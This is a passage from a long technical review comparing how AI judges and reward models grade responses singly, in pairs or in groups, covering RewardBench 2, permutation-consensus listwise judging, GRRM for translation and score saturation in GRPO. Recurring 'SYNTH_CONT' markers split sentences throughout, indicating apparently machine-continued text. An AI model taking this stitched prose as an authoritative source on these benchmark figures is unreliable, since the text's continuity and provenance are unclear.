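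The direction of the effect also varies by benchmark for at least one judge. On two other benchmarks, Mistral's γ stayed positive and Gemma's and Llama's stayed negative. Qwen had shown no effect on TruthfulQA, but its γ was +0.26 on one of these benchmarks and +0.46 on the other. A developer who wants to correct for the effect would have to measure it again for each task.

The model treats correct and wrong views as having equal and opposite effects, and it has no term for a shift that occurs whenever other views are visible. A judge that became stricter whenever it saw other views, correct or wrong, could therefore still have a γ of zero. The model also ignores whether the answer agrees with the six views. After six wrong views, some of the final answers repeated the wrong claim and others rejected it, and a judge might well score the two differently. So Mistral's positive γ doesn't prove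 that it favors answers that agree with the majority.

### When the other answer is known to be right

Nothing indicated which of the six views were correct. Guerra and colleagues also tested giving the judge the correct answer, labeled as such. The four open-weight judges rated the benchmark's correct answer and a wrong one for each of 1,500 questions from the three benchmarks.

| | Without the correct answer | With it |
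|---|---|---|
| Average rating of correct answers | 3.91 | 4.90 |
| Average rating of wrong answers | 2.32 | 1.60 |
| Difference | 1.59 | 3.30 |
| Correct answers rated 4 or 5 | 73.3% | 97.5% |

The difference more than doubled when the judges had a reference. These figures overstate the method's benefit, because the correct answer was apparently the same text as the reference, and the instructions changed from judging truthfulness to judging consistency with the reference. A real answer would be worded differently and might include claims that the reference doesn't cover. The ratings without a reference are still a reason for caution, because the judges gave more than a quarter of the correct answers a 3 or less and agreed only weakly with one another on ordinary answers (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.235). All four judges are small and date from 2024, so stronger ones should do better.

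This helps explain why a second answer improved the grades so little in localized factuality. Because that answer was unlabeled, it gave the judge another response to read but didn't show where the top of the scale is, as a labeled reference would.

### Judging videos

In *WorldReasonBench*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026) compared the two formats on generated videos. Each generator got a first frame and an instruction, such as to show what happens when someone pulls away a tablecloth, and had to produce a video with a plausible outcome. Fifteen annotators rated about 1,400 videos from 1 to 5 for reasoning, consistency over time and visual appeal. A weighted average of the three ratings gave each video one score, and these scores were used to label about 6,000 pairs of videos with the better video or a tie.

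The judge used the same three scales in the pointwise test, and named the better video or called a tie in the pairwise test. The best pairwise judge, Qwen3.5-9B, agreed with people on 74.35% of pairs, excluding ties, and no judge did as well with pointwise scores.

The advantage of showing responses in pairs is easy to overstate because the main pointwise figures include ties. Qwen3.5-9B's pointwise score of 57.8% should therefore be compared with its paired score of 67.1% with ties, not 74.35% without them. The only direct comparison without ties is for the larger Qwen3.5-27B, which scored 73.1% in pairs and 67.6% pointwise, a lead of 5.4 points. With ties included, Gemini 3.1 Flash did slightly better pointwise, at 55.8% against 54.4% in pairs.

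The human preferences came from ratings of individual videos, which should favor judges that also rate one video at a time. Most judges still did better when they compared videos. However, comparison was less reliable on close pairs, where it was needed more. The pairwise judge was right on 89.1% of the pairs that people rated more than 1.5 points apart, but on only 47.5% of those rated within half a point of each other.

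Wu and colleagues nonetheless recommend pointwise scores for training reward models, arguing that these scores are calibrated, so a 4 means the same quality for any video. Their evidence is a rank correlation of 0.655 between the best judge's scores and people's, but a rank correlation can't show calibration. If the judge had rated every video a full point too high, the correlation would be the same. They also asked the pairwise judge only for a winner, not for scores. Their recommendation makes practical sense, since a list of winners contains no grades. But their test doesn't show that grading answers one at a time works better than grading them side by side, and *MENLO* found the opposite for most qualities.

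A third method ranked the 11 generators better than pairwise comparison did. For each case, Wu and colleagues prepared five to seven questions with known answers. A model answered them from one video at a time, and a judge marked the answers right or wrong. Ranking the generators by their share of correct answers gave a correlation of 0.927 with the human ranking, and giving extra weight to questions about events and causes raised it to 0.955. The correlation for pairwise verdicts was 0.804. The pairwise ranking put two versions of OpenAI's Sora 2 first, while people preferred ByteDance's Seedance 2.0. The pairwise judge saw eight frames of each video regardless of length, so Sora's longer clips showed more events, which Wu and colleagues think the judge mistook for better reasoning. Eleven generators is a small sample, but the result, like the one with reference answers, suggests that known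 facts about the right outcome can help a judge more than a competing response does.

### Better order, less comparable grades

These findings are compatible, because a second answer can improve the order within a pair while shifting both grades away from the standard. Take the egg answers A (six minutes, then cold water) and B ("Six minutes."), and suppose that they deserve a 5 and a 4. Another user asks how to cook rice and gets two flawed answers, E and F, which deserve a 3 and a 2. Alone, the judge can't tell the answers to either prompt apart. With both in view, it can, but it pushes their grades too far apart:

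| Answer | Deserved grade | Graded alone | Graded beside the other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (eggs) | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| B (eggs) | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| E (rice) | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| F (rice) | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Grading each response alone produces ties on both prompts, while grading the responses side by side gives the better one a higher grade on both. Preference accuracy therefore rises from 0% to 100%, and macro-F1 over the four grades rises from 33% to 50%. But two of the four grades are exactly right with either method, much as in localized factuality.

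Suppose a developer keeps every answer graded 4 or higher. Using the separate grades, the developer correctly keeps A and B. Using the side-by-side grades, the developer keeps A and E, which means accepting a flawed rice answer and rejecting a correct egg answer. B got a 3 because it was graded alongside A, and E got a 4 because it was graded alongside F.

The same thing can happen within one prompt if the partners differ. B might get a 5 beside D, which only mentions that eggs contain protein. When Whitehouse and colleagues used grades as training rewards, they averaged each answer's grades over several partners, which makes the result depend less on any one partner. Averaging can't remove a difference between prompts, because a mediocre answer will still look good if all the other answers to its prompt are worse.

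Guerra and colleagues suggest having the judge rate an answer alone first and then report whether the other material changes its rating. The first rating would not depend on the other material, and any change would show how much that material matters. Where people have verified a correct answer, showing it with every candidate goes further, because the judge then sees all the candidates for a prompt beside the same answer and can treat that answer as correct.

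## Picking the best of four in RewardBench 2

A judge that reads four responses together has more to compare than one that reads two, but it can also be misled by their order in more ways. RewardBench 2 (Malik et al., 2025) includes software that can show a judge the same four responses either in one prompt or one at a time.

### How the items work

The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% are questions that people asked chatbots. In five of the domains, each prompt has one correct response and three incorrect ones, and the judge has to rank the correct one first.

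| Domain | Prompts | What sets the correct response apart |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It is accurate, while the others contain errors, some of them planted |
| Precise Instruction Following | 160 | It obeys an added rule, such as "Answer without the letter u" |
| Math | 183 | It reaches the right answer |
| Safety | 450 | It properly declines a request that the others go along with |
| Focus | 495 | It answers the question, while the others answer a slightly altered one |
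| Ties | 102 | Several responses are correct |

The labels are more reliable in some domains than in others. Malik and colleagues checked every Math item by hand, and software checks whether responses follow the added rules in Precise Instruction Following. The Factuality labels come from two language models, and requiring their labels to match eliminated about 30% of the items. A judge that is more accurate than those two models could lose points on items that both mislabeled.

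The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so a single prompt in Precise Instruction Following counts about three times as much as one in Focus.

### One prompt or four

In the list method, the judge sees all four responses and names the best. In the ratings method, it rates each response from 1 to 10 in a separate call, and the highest rating wins. A tie for the highest rating earns partial credit. According to Ecosyste.ms' *allenai/reward-bench*, a copy of the software's documentation, the list method is the default and the ratings method is optional.

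Malik and colleagues tried both methods but published only the better result for each model, so their table doesn't show how much any judge gained or lost by seeing all four responses. It also hides differences between domains, because each model's row shows only one method. A judge might do better with the list on Math, where it can check solutions against one another, and better with separate ratings on Focus, where the wrong responses resemble the attractive but off-topic ones in LLMBar.

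The scores hint at which method won. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which led the 2025 table with an average of 77.2%, got 55.3% on the 160 prompts in Precise Instruction Following. That equals 88.5 prompts, and the half suggests partial credit for a tie between separate ratings. GPT-4o's scores in the five best-of-4 domains all match whole numbers of prompts, as expected if it picked one winner from each list. This evidence is weak, because two half credits also add up to a whole number and the software might give fractions for other reasons, but if the inference is right, the table ranks judges that were doing different tasks.

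Choosing the higher of two scores also slightly inflates the judges' results, because one method will sometimes score higher by chance. With this many prompts, this probably raises the overall average by less than a point. A developer can get both scores for a particular judge by running the software twice with one setting changed.

When rating responses separately, the judges used few of the available numbers, so they tended to give several of the four responses the same rating, as Malik and colleagues observed. The design of the items makes such ties more likely. In Precise Instruction Following, one model wrote all four responses to a prompt, so they are about equally good apart from whether they follow the added rule. A judge that overlooks a stray letter "u" has little reason to give one response an 8 and another a 7.

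The partial credit is what a random choice among the tied responses would earn on average, so a tie hurts a judge about as much here as it would in best-of-N selection. In a Stanford database of item-level results from the benchmark by Malik and colleagues, only about 2% of the scores from 188 models are fractions. This is probably weak evidence of how often judges tie, because many of the models are presumably scalar reward models, whose long decimal scores rarely match.

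### When several answers are right

The Ties domain has prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers and any number of wrong ones. According to Hugging Face, which hosts the leaderboard, the score has two parts. The first checks whether every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one. The second checks whether the gap between the correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones.

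Suppose a judge gives "red" a 9, "green" an 8 and "brown" a 3. The correct answers are 1 point apart and the lower one is 5 points above "brown", so the judge passes both parts. If the scores are 9, 5 and 4 instead, the judge still passes the first part because both correct answers score above "brown". It fails the second because the correct answers are 4 points apart and the lower one is only 1 point above "brown".

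This test can't score a judge that only names a winner, because picking "red" doesn't show whether the judge would rate "green" nearly as high or no higher than "brown". Coarse ratings work well here, since a judge that gives every color of the rainbow a 10 and everything else a 1 gets full marks. On Math, rating this coarsely loses points.

Some Ties prompts have more than 20 answers, and the software always has the judge rate each answer in this domain separately. A sixth of a judge's overall score therefore comes from separate ratings, even if the judge sees the answers together in the other five domains.

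The domain matters for training because a reward model that scores "red" higher than "green" for no good reason will train a chatbot to say "red". GRPO can make this worse by magnifying small differences in score within a group of responses.

### Scores since 2025

Newer models score well above the 2025 table's best result of 55.3% on Precise Instruction Following, the domain where that table's scores were lowest. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, March 2026) reported 79.4% for Gemini 3 Flash and 71.3% for GPT-5-mini. Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar reward model with only 8 billion parameters, got 64.4%.

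The two Gemini results may come from different methods. Wen and colleagues usually had judges compare responses in pairs and then combined the verdicts, so some of the 24-point gain could come from the pairwise format, though most of it probably comes from better models.

### Shuffling the list and judging it again

A judge's favorite among four responses may change with their order. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation*, deal with this by running the judge several times:

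1. The judge reads the prompt and all four responses in one order. It ranks them by factual reliability and gives each a score from 0 to 100. It also flags major errors, unsupported details and appropriate caution.
2. It does the same for six more orders. Every prompt uses the same seven orders.
3. Software matches the verdicts to the original responses and combines them into one consensus score for each response.

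The formula for the consensus score is

consensus = 0.50 × S + 0.25 × R + 0.20 × T + 0.05 × U

S is the response's average score. R is its average rank on a scale where first place is worth 100, second 67, third 33 and last 0. T is the percentage of orders in which it had the top score, and U is the percentage in which the judge credited it with appropriate caution. The flags for errors and unsupported details can influence the judge's scores but aren't part of the formula, because in early tests an extra penalty for them was too harsh on cautious, incomplete answers.

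Suppose response A averages 84 points and comes first in five orders and second in two. Response B averages 82, with two first places and five second places. Neither gets credit for caution. A's consensus score is 42 + 22.6 + 14.3 = 78.9, and B's is 41 + 19.0 + 5.7 = 65.8. A judge that read the list only once would have picked B if it had seen one of the two orders that put B first.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on 300 Factuality prompts:

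| Judge | One order | Seven orders | Prompts improved | Prompts made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 89.3% | 30 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.0% | 85.0% | 39 | 15 |

GPT-4.1 had the best Factuality score in the 2025 table, at 82.9%. The method removed about a third of the errors for both of the newer judges, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Huang and colleagues read through the verdicts and found that those from a single order often favored polished answers with unsupported dates or sources, while the consensus more often chose a safer answer.

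It's less clear that shuffling explains the whole improvement. Seven runs also average out the judge's ordinary randomness, and Huang and colleagues report no comparison with seven runs in the same order. Wen and colleagues found that repeated runs can help even without shuffling. When the language model GLM-4.6 checked single responses against a list of requirements, taking the majority of seven checks raised its rank correlation with the human labels from 0.422 to 0.484. A smaller model, Qwen3-32B, gained only 0.013.

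### What the error bound assumes

Huang and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for the method. Let q be the probability that the judge puts the best response first in a random order. If q is above ½ and the results for different orders are independent, a majority vote over K orders (K being odd) is wrong with a probability of at most

exp(−2K(q − ½)²)

The bound shrinks quickly as K grows, but it isn't much use at K = 7. With q = 0.84, close to GPT-5.4's accuracy with one order, it guarantees an error rate of at most 20%, but the judge's error rate with one order is already about 16%.

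If q were 0.84 for every prompt and the orders were independent, a majority of seven would be wrong only 1.5% of the time, but the actual error rate was 10.7%. The consensus formula isn't a simple majority vote, but that can hardly explain a sevenfold difference. Many of the judge's errors must persist across orders, probably because it treats a false claim as true wherever the claim appears. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the orders aren't exactly independent.

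Voting can also do harm. If most orders lead the judge to the same wrong response, adding votes makes that response more likely to win. This may have happened on some of the 29 prompts where a correct choice became a wrong one.

### What seven readings cost

If each response is 500 tokens and the question and instructions add 100, as in the egg example's table, one list of four takes 2,100 input tokens and seven lists take 14,700. Rating the four responses separately takes 2,400. A round robin that compares every pair in both orders takes 13,200, slightly less than the seven lists. The judge also writes a short rationale for each response in each of the seven runs, or 28 rationales per prompt.

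Huang and colleagues compared seven lists only with one list. Their results show that a list judge improves when it sees the responses in more orders, but not that this is the best use of the tokens. Averaging several separate ratings of each response might have done as well.

The test on JudgeBench, which has pairs of responses to hard questions with objectively correct answers, used a different method. The judge compared each pair in both orders. If the two orders gave different winners, a second judge first worked out its own answer to the question, and the original verdict changed only if this judge agreed with the new one. The score rose by 2.7 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With only 100 pairs per judge, gains of that size could be due to chance. The second judge's own answer may also have helped, much as a reference answer does, so the result is weak evidence about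 the effect of order.

### Overlapping groups of three

In *Scoring, Reasoning, and Selecting the Best!*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2025) use smaller groups instead of the full list. They collect one answer from each of four small language models and have the same four models judge all the answers.

Chen and colleagues use a method they call flipped-triple scoring. For each judge, they arrange the four answers in a random circle, say A, B, C, D. The judge scores them in overlapping groups of three (ABC, BCD, CDA and DAB), then scores each group again in reverse order (CBA, DCB, ADC and BAD). Each answer gets six scores from each judge, and the judge's final score for it is their average. The method gives judges other answers for reference because Chen and colleagues found that judges scoring one answer at a time tend to default to a particular score.

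Each answer appears equally often in each position, so a constant bias toward one position cancels out. For example, A comes first in ABC, last in CDA and in the middle in DAB, and the reversed groups add one more of each. With four answers, each one also appears equally often with each of the others.

That second kind of balance disappears in longer lists. With eight answers, each shares a group with only the two answers on each side of it and never with the other three. An answer with weak neighbors may look better than it should, and its neighbors depend on the shuffle. However, eight answers take only 16 calls and 25,600 input tokens per judge, less than half the tokens of a round robin in both orders.

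Over four tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and instruction following, the answers chosen using all four judges scored 67.4% on average. Choosing at random gave 54.2%, and always using the best single model gave 62.7%. With only one of the models as judge, scores ranged from 62.1% to 66.4%. The selection system clearly works, but these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the triples. Isolating it would require the same judges to score each answer alone six times.

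### Longer lists and longer documents

The number of responses in a list might matter as much as their order. In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) had judges rank two, three or four responses to tasks based on long documents of up to 128,000 tokens. They used 300 lists of each size.

| Judge | Two responses | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.1% | 14.4% | 8.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 27.3% | 18.9% | 11.2% |
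| Con-J-Qwen2-7B, after training on long documents | 37.3% | 23.9% | 18.3% |
| Random order | 50% | 33.3% | 25% |

The scores fall steeply as the lists grow, but so does the score for guessing. Tang and colleagues' formula gives credit for each response in its correct place, so a random order earns the percentages in the last row. However, they give the chance levels as 50%, 16.7% and 4.2%, which are the odds of guessing a whole ranking of two, three or four responses correctly. By that standard, Gemini would be worse than chance with two responses and twice as good as chance with four.

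The scores fit the formula. One judge got 0.1% on the lists of three, which matches one correctly placed response out of 900. If the score counted fully correct rankings, the lowest possible result above zero would be 0.3%, or one out of 300.

All the judges in the table therefore scored below chance, whatever the number of responses. Poor judgment alone rarely produces scores that low. Tang and colleagues blame answers in the wrong format, which presumably scored zero. Even after training, Con-J-Qwen2-7B scored about three quarters of the chance level with two, three and four responses. A judge that ranked at random and failed to give a usable ranking a quarter of the time would score almost the same. Gemini's scores fell faster than chance, from 78% of the chance level with two responses to 34% with four, but format errors could explain this too.

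Asking for a ranking seems to have caused trouble even with only two responses. Gemini's accuracy averaged 59% over seven kinds of task when it chose the better of two responses, but it scored 39% when it had to rank two. The items were different, so the gap is approximate, but the number of responses can't explain it.

Document length affected some judges' accuracy. Llama-3.3-70B chose the better of two responses 74.9% of the time with documents of about 4,000 tokens and 44.5% with about 16,000. Gemini stayed at around 57% at both lengths and reached 80.9% at 128,000. Eight responses of 2,000 tokens each also total about 16,000 tokens, so an older judge might struggle with them for the same reason. But the judge would have to evaluate all of that text, which is a different task from finding the relevant passage in a document.

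### Ranking seven responses without a long list

*IF-RewardBench* also covers rankings of several responses, but its judges never read more than two at a time. The benchmark has 842 instructions with about seven responses each, and the same model wrote all the responses to a given instruction. People marked which of the instruction's requirements each response met. One response counts as better than another only if it meets every requirement the other meets and at least one more.

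Wen and colleagues tested two ways of ranking the responses. In the first, the judge sees one response at a time with a checklist of requirements, and the response's score is the share of requirements the judge marks as met. In the second, the judge compares every pair of responses without a checklist, and software converts the results into Elo ratings.

The ranking results are Kendall correlations, which are 1 for a perfect order, 0 on average for a random one and −1 for a reversed one. They can't be compared directly with accuracy on RewardBench 2, where guessing among four responses gives 25%. A correlation of 0.25 without ties means that 62.5% of pairs are in the right order.

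In a separate test on 300 new instructions, the judges chose the best of eight responses. The last two columns give the share of requirements that the chosen responses met.

| Judge | Correlation: checklist | Correlation: pairs | Best of eight: checklist | Best of eight: pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.572 | 0.513 | 85.1% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.519 | 0.456 | 83.8% | 85.7% |
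| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.395 | 0.288 | 82.0% | 83.5% |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.422 | 0.270 | 81.7% | 83.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.238 | 0.054 | 81.0% | 80.9% |

Checking responses one at a time gave better rankings for every judge in the table. People using the checklist reached 0.755. But the checklist gave the judge information it didn't have when comparing pairs, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the format.

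The difference is clearest when a developer's instructions conflict with the user's. The checklist contains the developer's rules, which are supposed to take priority. Without the checklist, most judges preferred responses that obeyed the user. GLM-4.6's correlation on these instructions was −0.568, so it usually ranked worse responses above better ones.

When choosing the best of eight responses, 8 of the 12 judges that Wen and colleagues tested both ways did slightly better with pairs. Ties are a likely reason. The instructions in the main benchmark have about five requirements on average, which allows only six possible scores, so several of eight similar responses will often share the highest one. When that happened, Wen and colleagues used the average quality of the tied responses, so a checklist could rank the whole group well and still fail to single out the best.

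## Ranking machine translations as a group

Four translations of one sentence may differ by a single word, and a judge that reads them separately may find nothing wrong with any of them. *GRRM* (2026), from Nanjing University's natural language processing group (NJUNLP), presents a judge that reads them together. The Group Relative Reward Model (GRRM) takes a source sentence and two to four translations, writes an analysis comparing the translations, ranks them, and gives each a whole-number score from 0 to 10.

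For example, the English sentence "I have a frog in my throat" means that the speaker is hoarse. Of two Chinese translations, GRRM gives an 8 to the one that says the speaker's throat is a bit hoarse and a 3 to the one that says there seems to be a frog in it.

### How GRRM learned to rank

GRRM is a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. To make its training data, the researchers had a translation model translate each sentence in a Chinese–English collection several times. Half the time, they also added the human reference translation to the group. Gemini-2.5-Pro then ranked and scored the translations in each group.

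Training had two stages. In the first, GRRM learned to imitate Gemini's judgments. The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which GRRM wrote eight judgments of each group and earned a reward for each one:

reward = consistency × (ranking accuracy + margin score)

Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs that GRRM puts in the same order as Gemini. The margin score is an average over all pairs of how closely the gap between GRRM's scores matches the gap between Gemini's. A pair scores 1 if the gaps are equal, 0.6 if they differ by one point, 0.2 if they differ by two, and 0 if they differ by more. Consistency is 1 if GRRM's ranking agrees with its own scores and 0 otherwise.

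Suppose there are three translations of the frog sentence:

| Translation | Gemini's score | GRRM's score |
|---|---|---|
| A: "My throat is a bit hoarse." | 8 | 8 |
| B: "My throat hurts." | 5 | 4 |
| C: "There seems to be a frog in my throat." | 3 | 5 |

GRRM orders A and B correctly, and A and C, but not B and C, so its ranking accuracy is 2/3, or 0.67. The gap between A and B is 4 points instead of 3, which scores 0.6. The gap between A and C is 3 points instead of 5, which scores 0.2. B is 1 point below C instead of 2 points above it, which scores 0. The margin score is the average of these three scores, 0.8/3, or 0.27, and the total reward is 0.93 out of a possible 2.

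If GRRM had written the correct ranking "A, B, C" above these scores, it would have received no reward, because the scores put C ahead of B. This rule is much stricter than the small bonus Yu and colleagues used, which didn't stop their model from contradicting itself.

Scores of 10, 7 and 5 would have earned the full reward, as would Gemini's 8, 5 and 3, because the gaps between scores are the same in both sets. The second stage therefore trains GRRM on how far apart to score translations of the same sentence, but not on keeping the meaning of an 8 consistent across sentences.

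### When every translation gets top marks

GRRM is designed to deal with **score saturation**, which happens when a judge gives so many responses the maximum score that its scores no longer distinguish them. GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every translation scores 10.

The judges often gave translations the top score when scoring them one at a time. Across seven test sets, Gemini-2.5-Pro gave the top score to 28–64% of translations scored alone and 22–40% of those scored in groups. The drop was larger for DeepSeek-R1, from 19–47% to 3–13%.

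Scoring translations together can help a model catch mistakes. For example, a Chinese restaurant sign offers customers 75% of the usual price, which is a 25% discount. When DeepSeek-R1 scored "All menu items are 75% off today" and "All menu items are 25% off today" separately, it gave both a 10. When it scored them together, it gave the first a 1 and the second a 10. Both sentences are fluent English, so the mistake is easy to miss without the other translation for comparison.

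Other distinctions seem less important. In three translations of a headline, democracy in Afghanistan depends on women's political "status", "role" or "clout". Gemini gave each translation a 10 when it scored them separately, and a 10, a 9 and an 8 when it scored them together. GRPO can learn from the differences in the group scores, but many readers would accept any of the three words.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, provide some theory for why saturation slows training. They define reward variance as the variance of the rewards that a reward model gives to the responses a language model is likely to write. They proved that the training time needed to improve the responses by a given amount has a lower bound proportional to

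(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the lower bound rises by a factor of 10. A reward model that ranks every pair correctly but gives scores that are too close together can therefore train a language model more slowly than a less accurate reward model. The proof assumes very small training steps and exact gradients, but experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters fit the theory. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can partly offset this effect, but not when the scores are identical.

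*From Absolute to Relative* raises a similar concern about group-based training in general, and adds that reward models with unstable score ranges distort the group average. It too proposes replacing absolute scores with relative ones.

### How accurate the rankings were

The researchers tested judges on five sets of translations that people had rated and on a challenge set of 396 pairs with many idioms, slang and specialized terms. In the rated sets, each group had two to four translations and always included those with the highest and lowest human ratings, which makes ranking easier than in a random group.

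The figures below are ranking accuracies in percent. The "pointwise written judge" is a model the researchers trained to write an assessment and a score for one translation at a time. The Bradley-Terry model and CometKiwi-XXL, an established translation metric, are scalar models that also read one translation at a time.

| Judge | Translations read | Challenge set | Average of the other five | Average of all six |
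|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | one | 51.3 | 57.2 | 56.2 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | group | 88.9 | 66.4 | 70.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | one | 47.2 | 52.6 | 51.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | group | 81.8 | 64.9 | 67.7 |
| Pointwise written judge | one | 38.4 | 50.6 | 48.6 |
| CometKiwi-XXL | one | 46.7 | 62.8 | 60.2 |
| Bradley-Terry model | one | 58.8 | 62.8 | 62.1 |
| GRRM | group | 73.9 | 62.5 | 64.4 |

Both large judges did better on every set when they saw the translations as a group, and they improved by far the most on the challenge set. Gemini gained almost 38 points there and about 9 on the other sets.

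GRRM's lead over the Bradley-Terry model, 64.38% against 62.11%, comes entirely from the challenge set. On the other five sets, GRRM, the Bradley-Terry model and CometKiwi are practically tied. NJUNLP's code page lists slightly different results for GRRM (70.4% on the challenge set and 64.0% overall), but the averages without the challenge set still differ by at most a tenth of a point.

Ties probably explain much of this pattern, since the written judges often tie and the scalar models almost never do. On the five ordinary sets, the pointwise written judge was 12 points behind the Bradley-Terry model, although both score one translation at a time. So when GRRM beats the written judge on these sets, some of its lead likely comes from avoiding ties, which a scalar model can do without seeing the whole group.

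On the challenge set, breaking ties doesn't seem to be enough. The two scalar models hardly ever tied there either, but they got only 46.7% and 58.8% of pairs right. Two smaller translation metrics that see a second translation while scoring got about 66%. This suggests that the second translation contains information that helps with idioms and slang, and that GRRM's written analysis may help further.

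Still, the size of Gemini's gain on the challenge set depends on how the test treats ties. If ties count as wrong, which the low scores of the pointwise judges suggest, a judge loses more by tying than by guessing. If Gemini had tied on 40% of the pairs when it read translations separately, its score of 51.3% would mean that it ranked about 85% of the other pairs correctly. With half credit for ties, as in the tests by Wang and colleagues, it would score 71%, and reading the translations as a group would have added at most 18 points instead of 38.

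### Labels and references that may favor group judging

Gemini was given the whole group of translations when it produced the training labels, so its score for one translation may depend on the others. GRRM can learn this dependence because it is given the same group. A model that has to predict the exact score without the other translations can't, which may be part of why the pointwise written judge did so badly.

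This doesn't explain GRRM's lead over the Bradley-Terry model, however. On held-out groups that Gemini had labeled, the Bradley-Terry model was 82.6% accurate and GRRM 83.2%. The Bradley-Terry model only needs to learn which of two translations is better, and it could evidently predict most of Gemini's group verdicts by scoring each translation separately. The label problem also doesn't affect the comparison of Gemini with itself, or of DeepSeek-R1 with itself, because neither was trained on these labels.

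Another weakness of the challenge set is that each pair contains a human reference translation and a model's translation, and the human one counts as better. A judge could do well by recognizing the human translation, which is probably easier when it sees both. GRRM's training could have helped it do this, since the candidates included human references. But Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 had no such training and gained even more from seeing both translations, and the Bradley-Terry model did much worse than GRRM even though it probably learned from the same groups.

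So recognizing human writing could explain some of the effect, but it can't easily explain all of it. A cleaner test would use pairs in which models wrote both translations and experts had marked the errors. Until such a test is run, the gains of 9 and 12 points on the ordinary sets are a safer guide to how much large judges benefit from reading a group than the gains of 38 and 35 points on the challenge set.

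### GRRM as a training reward

The researchers then used GRPO to train a translation model with several different rewards. The model wrote four translations of each sentence, to match the largest groups GRRM had seen in training. The table shows how OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored the resulting translations. The BLEURT metric compares a translation with a human reference.

| Reward | Chinese to English | English to Chinese | English to seven European languages | Challenge: Chinese to English | Challenge: English to Chinese |
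|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before GRPO) | 85.5 | 76.8 | 65.7 | 80.8 | 74.3 |
| BLEURT | 88.2 | 85.5 | 82.0 | 83.4 | 81.9 |
| CometKiwi | 88.8 | 84.5 | 75.4 | 82.6 | 79.4 |
| Bradley-Terry model | 88.9 | 77.0 | 64.9 | 85.6 | 66.9 |
| Pointwise written judge | 89.0 | 45.5 | 8.2 | 84.3 | 46.4 |
| GRRM | 89.9 | 87.9 | 83.9 | 87.3 | 84.4 |

GRRM gave the best results in every column. For ordinary translation into English, all the rewards gave results within two points of each other. When translating out of English, the models trained with the Bradley-Terry reward and the pointwise written judge often answered in English instead of the requested language. Those two rewards had evidently given high scores to fluent text even when it was in the wrong language.

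Reading four translations together should make this mistake easier to notice, as long as at least one is in the right language. If all four are in English, a group judge can still rank them by how good the English is, and GRPO will reinforce the best one. The researchers acknowledge that when the whole group is poor, its best member still gets a high relative score. GRPO ignores the absolute level of pointwise scores too, but if a pointwise judge gave four bad translations the same low score, GRPO would not reinforce any of them.

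BLEURT's results show that a reward can score translations separately without causing a collapse. BLEURT was less than two points behind GRRM on the European languages, though it had the human reference to compare with and GRRM did not.

The Bradley-Terry reward's failure depended on the model being trained. That translation model reasoned in writing before it translated, and it had previously been fine-tuned only on Chinese and English. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a model that translated directly and had been fine-tuned on many languages, the Bradley-Terry reward led to 78.2 points on the European languages and GRRM to 78.9. On ordinary translation into Chinese, the Bradley-Terry reward was slightly ahead, at 85.4 against 85.2. The pointwise written judge still failed, with 7.1 points on the European languages. GRRM was therefore the more robust reward, but a scalar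 model that read one translation at a time did nearly as well when used to train the second translation model.

GRRM can also choose the best of four translations. For the reasoning model before GRPO, this raised the average score from 77.4 to 82.5. Once the model had been trained with GRRM, the gain shrank to 0.7 points, from 87.6 to 88.3, presumably because its translations already scored well under GRRM.

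### Group rewards outside translation

*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses group comparisons to train a model that writes long research reports. The model writes eight reports on each question, and a judge compares them in small groups using a rubric. In one version, the judge sees two reports at a time, and the winner gets a point and advances. In another, it sees four and two advance. The tournament runs several times, with the reports reshuffled each time, and each report's reward is its total points.

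After two rounds of training, the best version scored 55.1, compared with 50.6 for a reward based on all 28 pairwise comparisons. Training with a judge that gave each report a single score reached only 32.1, no better than before training. But a pointwise method that used separate scores for each rubric item reached 50.7, so better use of pointwise scores closed most of the gap to the best version.

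Judging the tournament method by its best version makes it look stronger than it usually is. Yang and colleagues tried ten versions, which scored from 46.0 to 55.1 with no clear relation to the number of repeats. The average was 51.8, only about one point above the best alternatives. The same Qwen model supplied the rewards and graded the final reports, so part of any gain may reflect that model's biases.

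Yang and colleagues also warn that a tournament reward can't be used to tell whether training is working. A report's reward depends on the seven others, so if all eight get better, the rewards stay the same. GRRM's rewards have a similar limitation because its scores have no fixed meaning across groups. During training, the pointwise judge's rewards quickly rose almost to the maximum, while GRRM's rose slowly and stayed below it. That fits the account of saturation, but the quality of the translations is better evidence than the reward curve.

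*RankBuffer* (2026) keeps some earlier responses to each prompt and uses them as anchors when it ranks new ones. With anchors, a judge can tell whether a whole group has improved, but the reward leaves this information out because it depends only on a response's rank among the new ones. With four new responses, the rewards are always −1, −0.33, +0.33 and +1, whether all four beat the anchors or none do.

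### Steadier rewards for reasoning about images

Comparing responses might also make a judge's rewards less random. In *Prioritizing the Best*, Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026) tested this with a model that answers questions about images. Software can check the final answer, but a right answer may follow bad reasoning. In one case, the model's reasoning led to −11, but it gave 10 as its final answer and got full credit.

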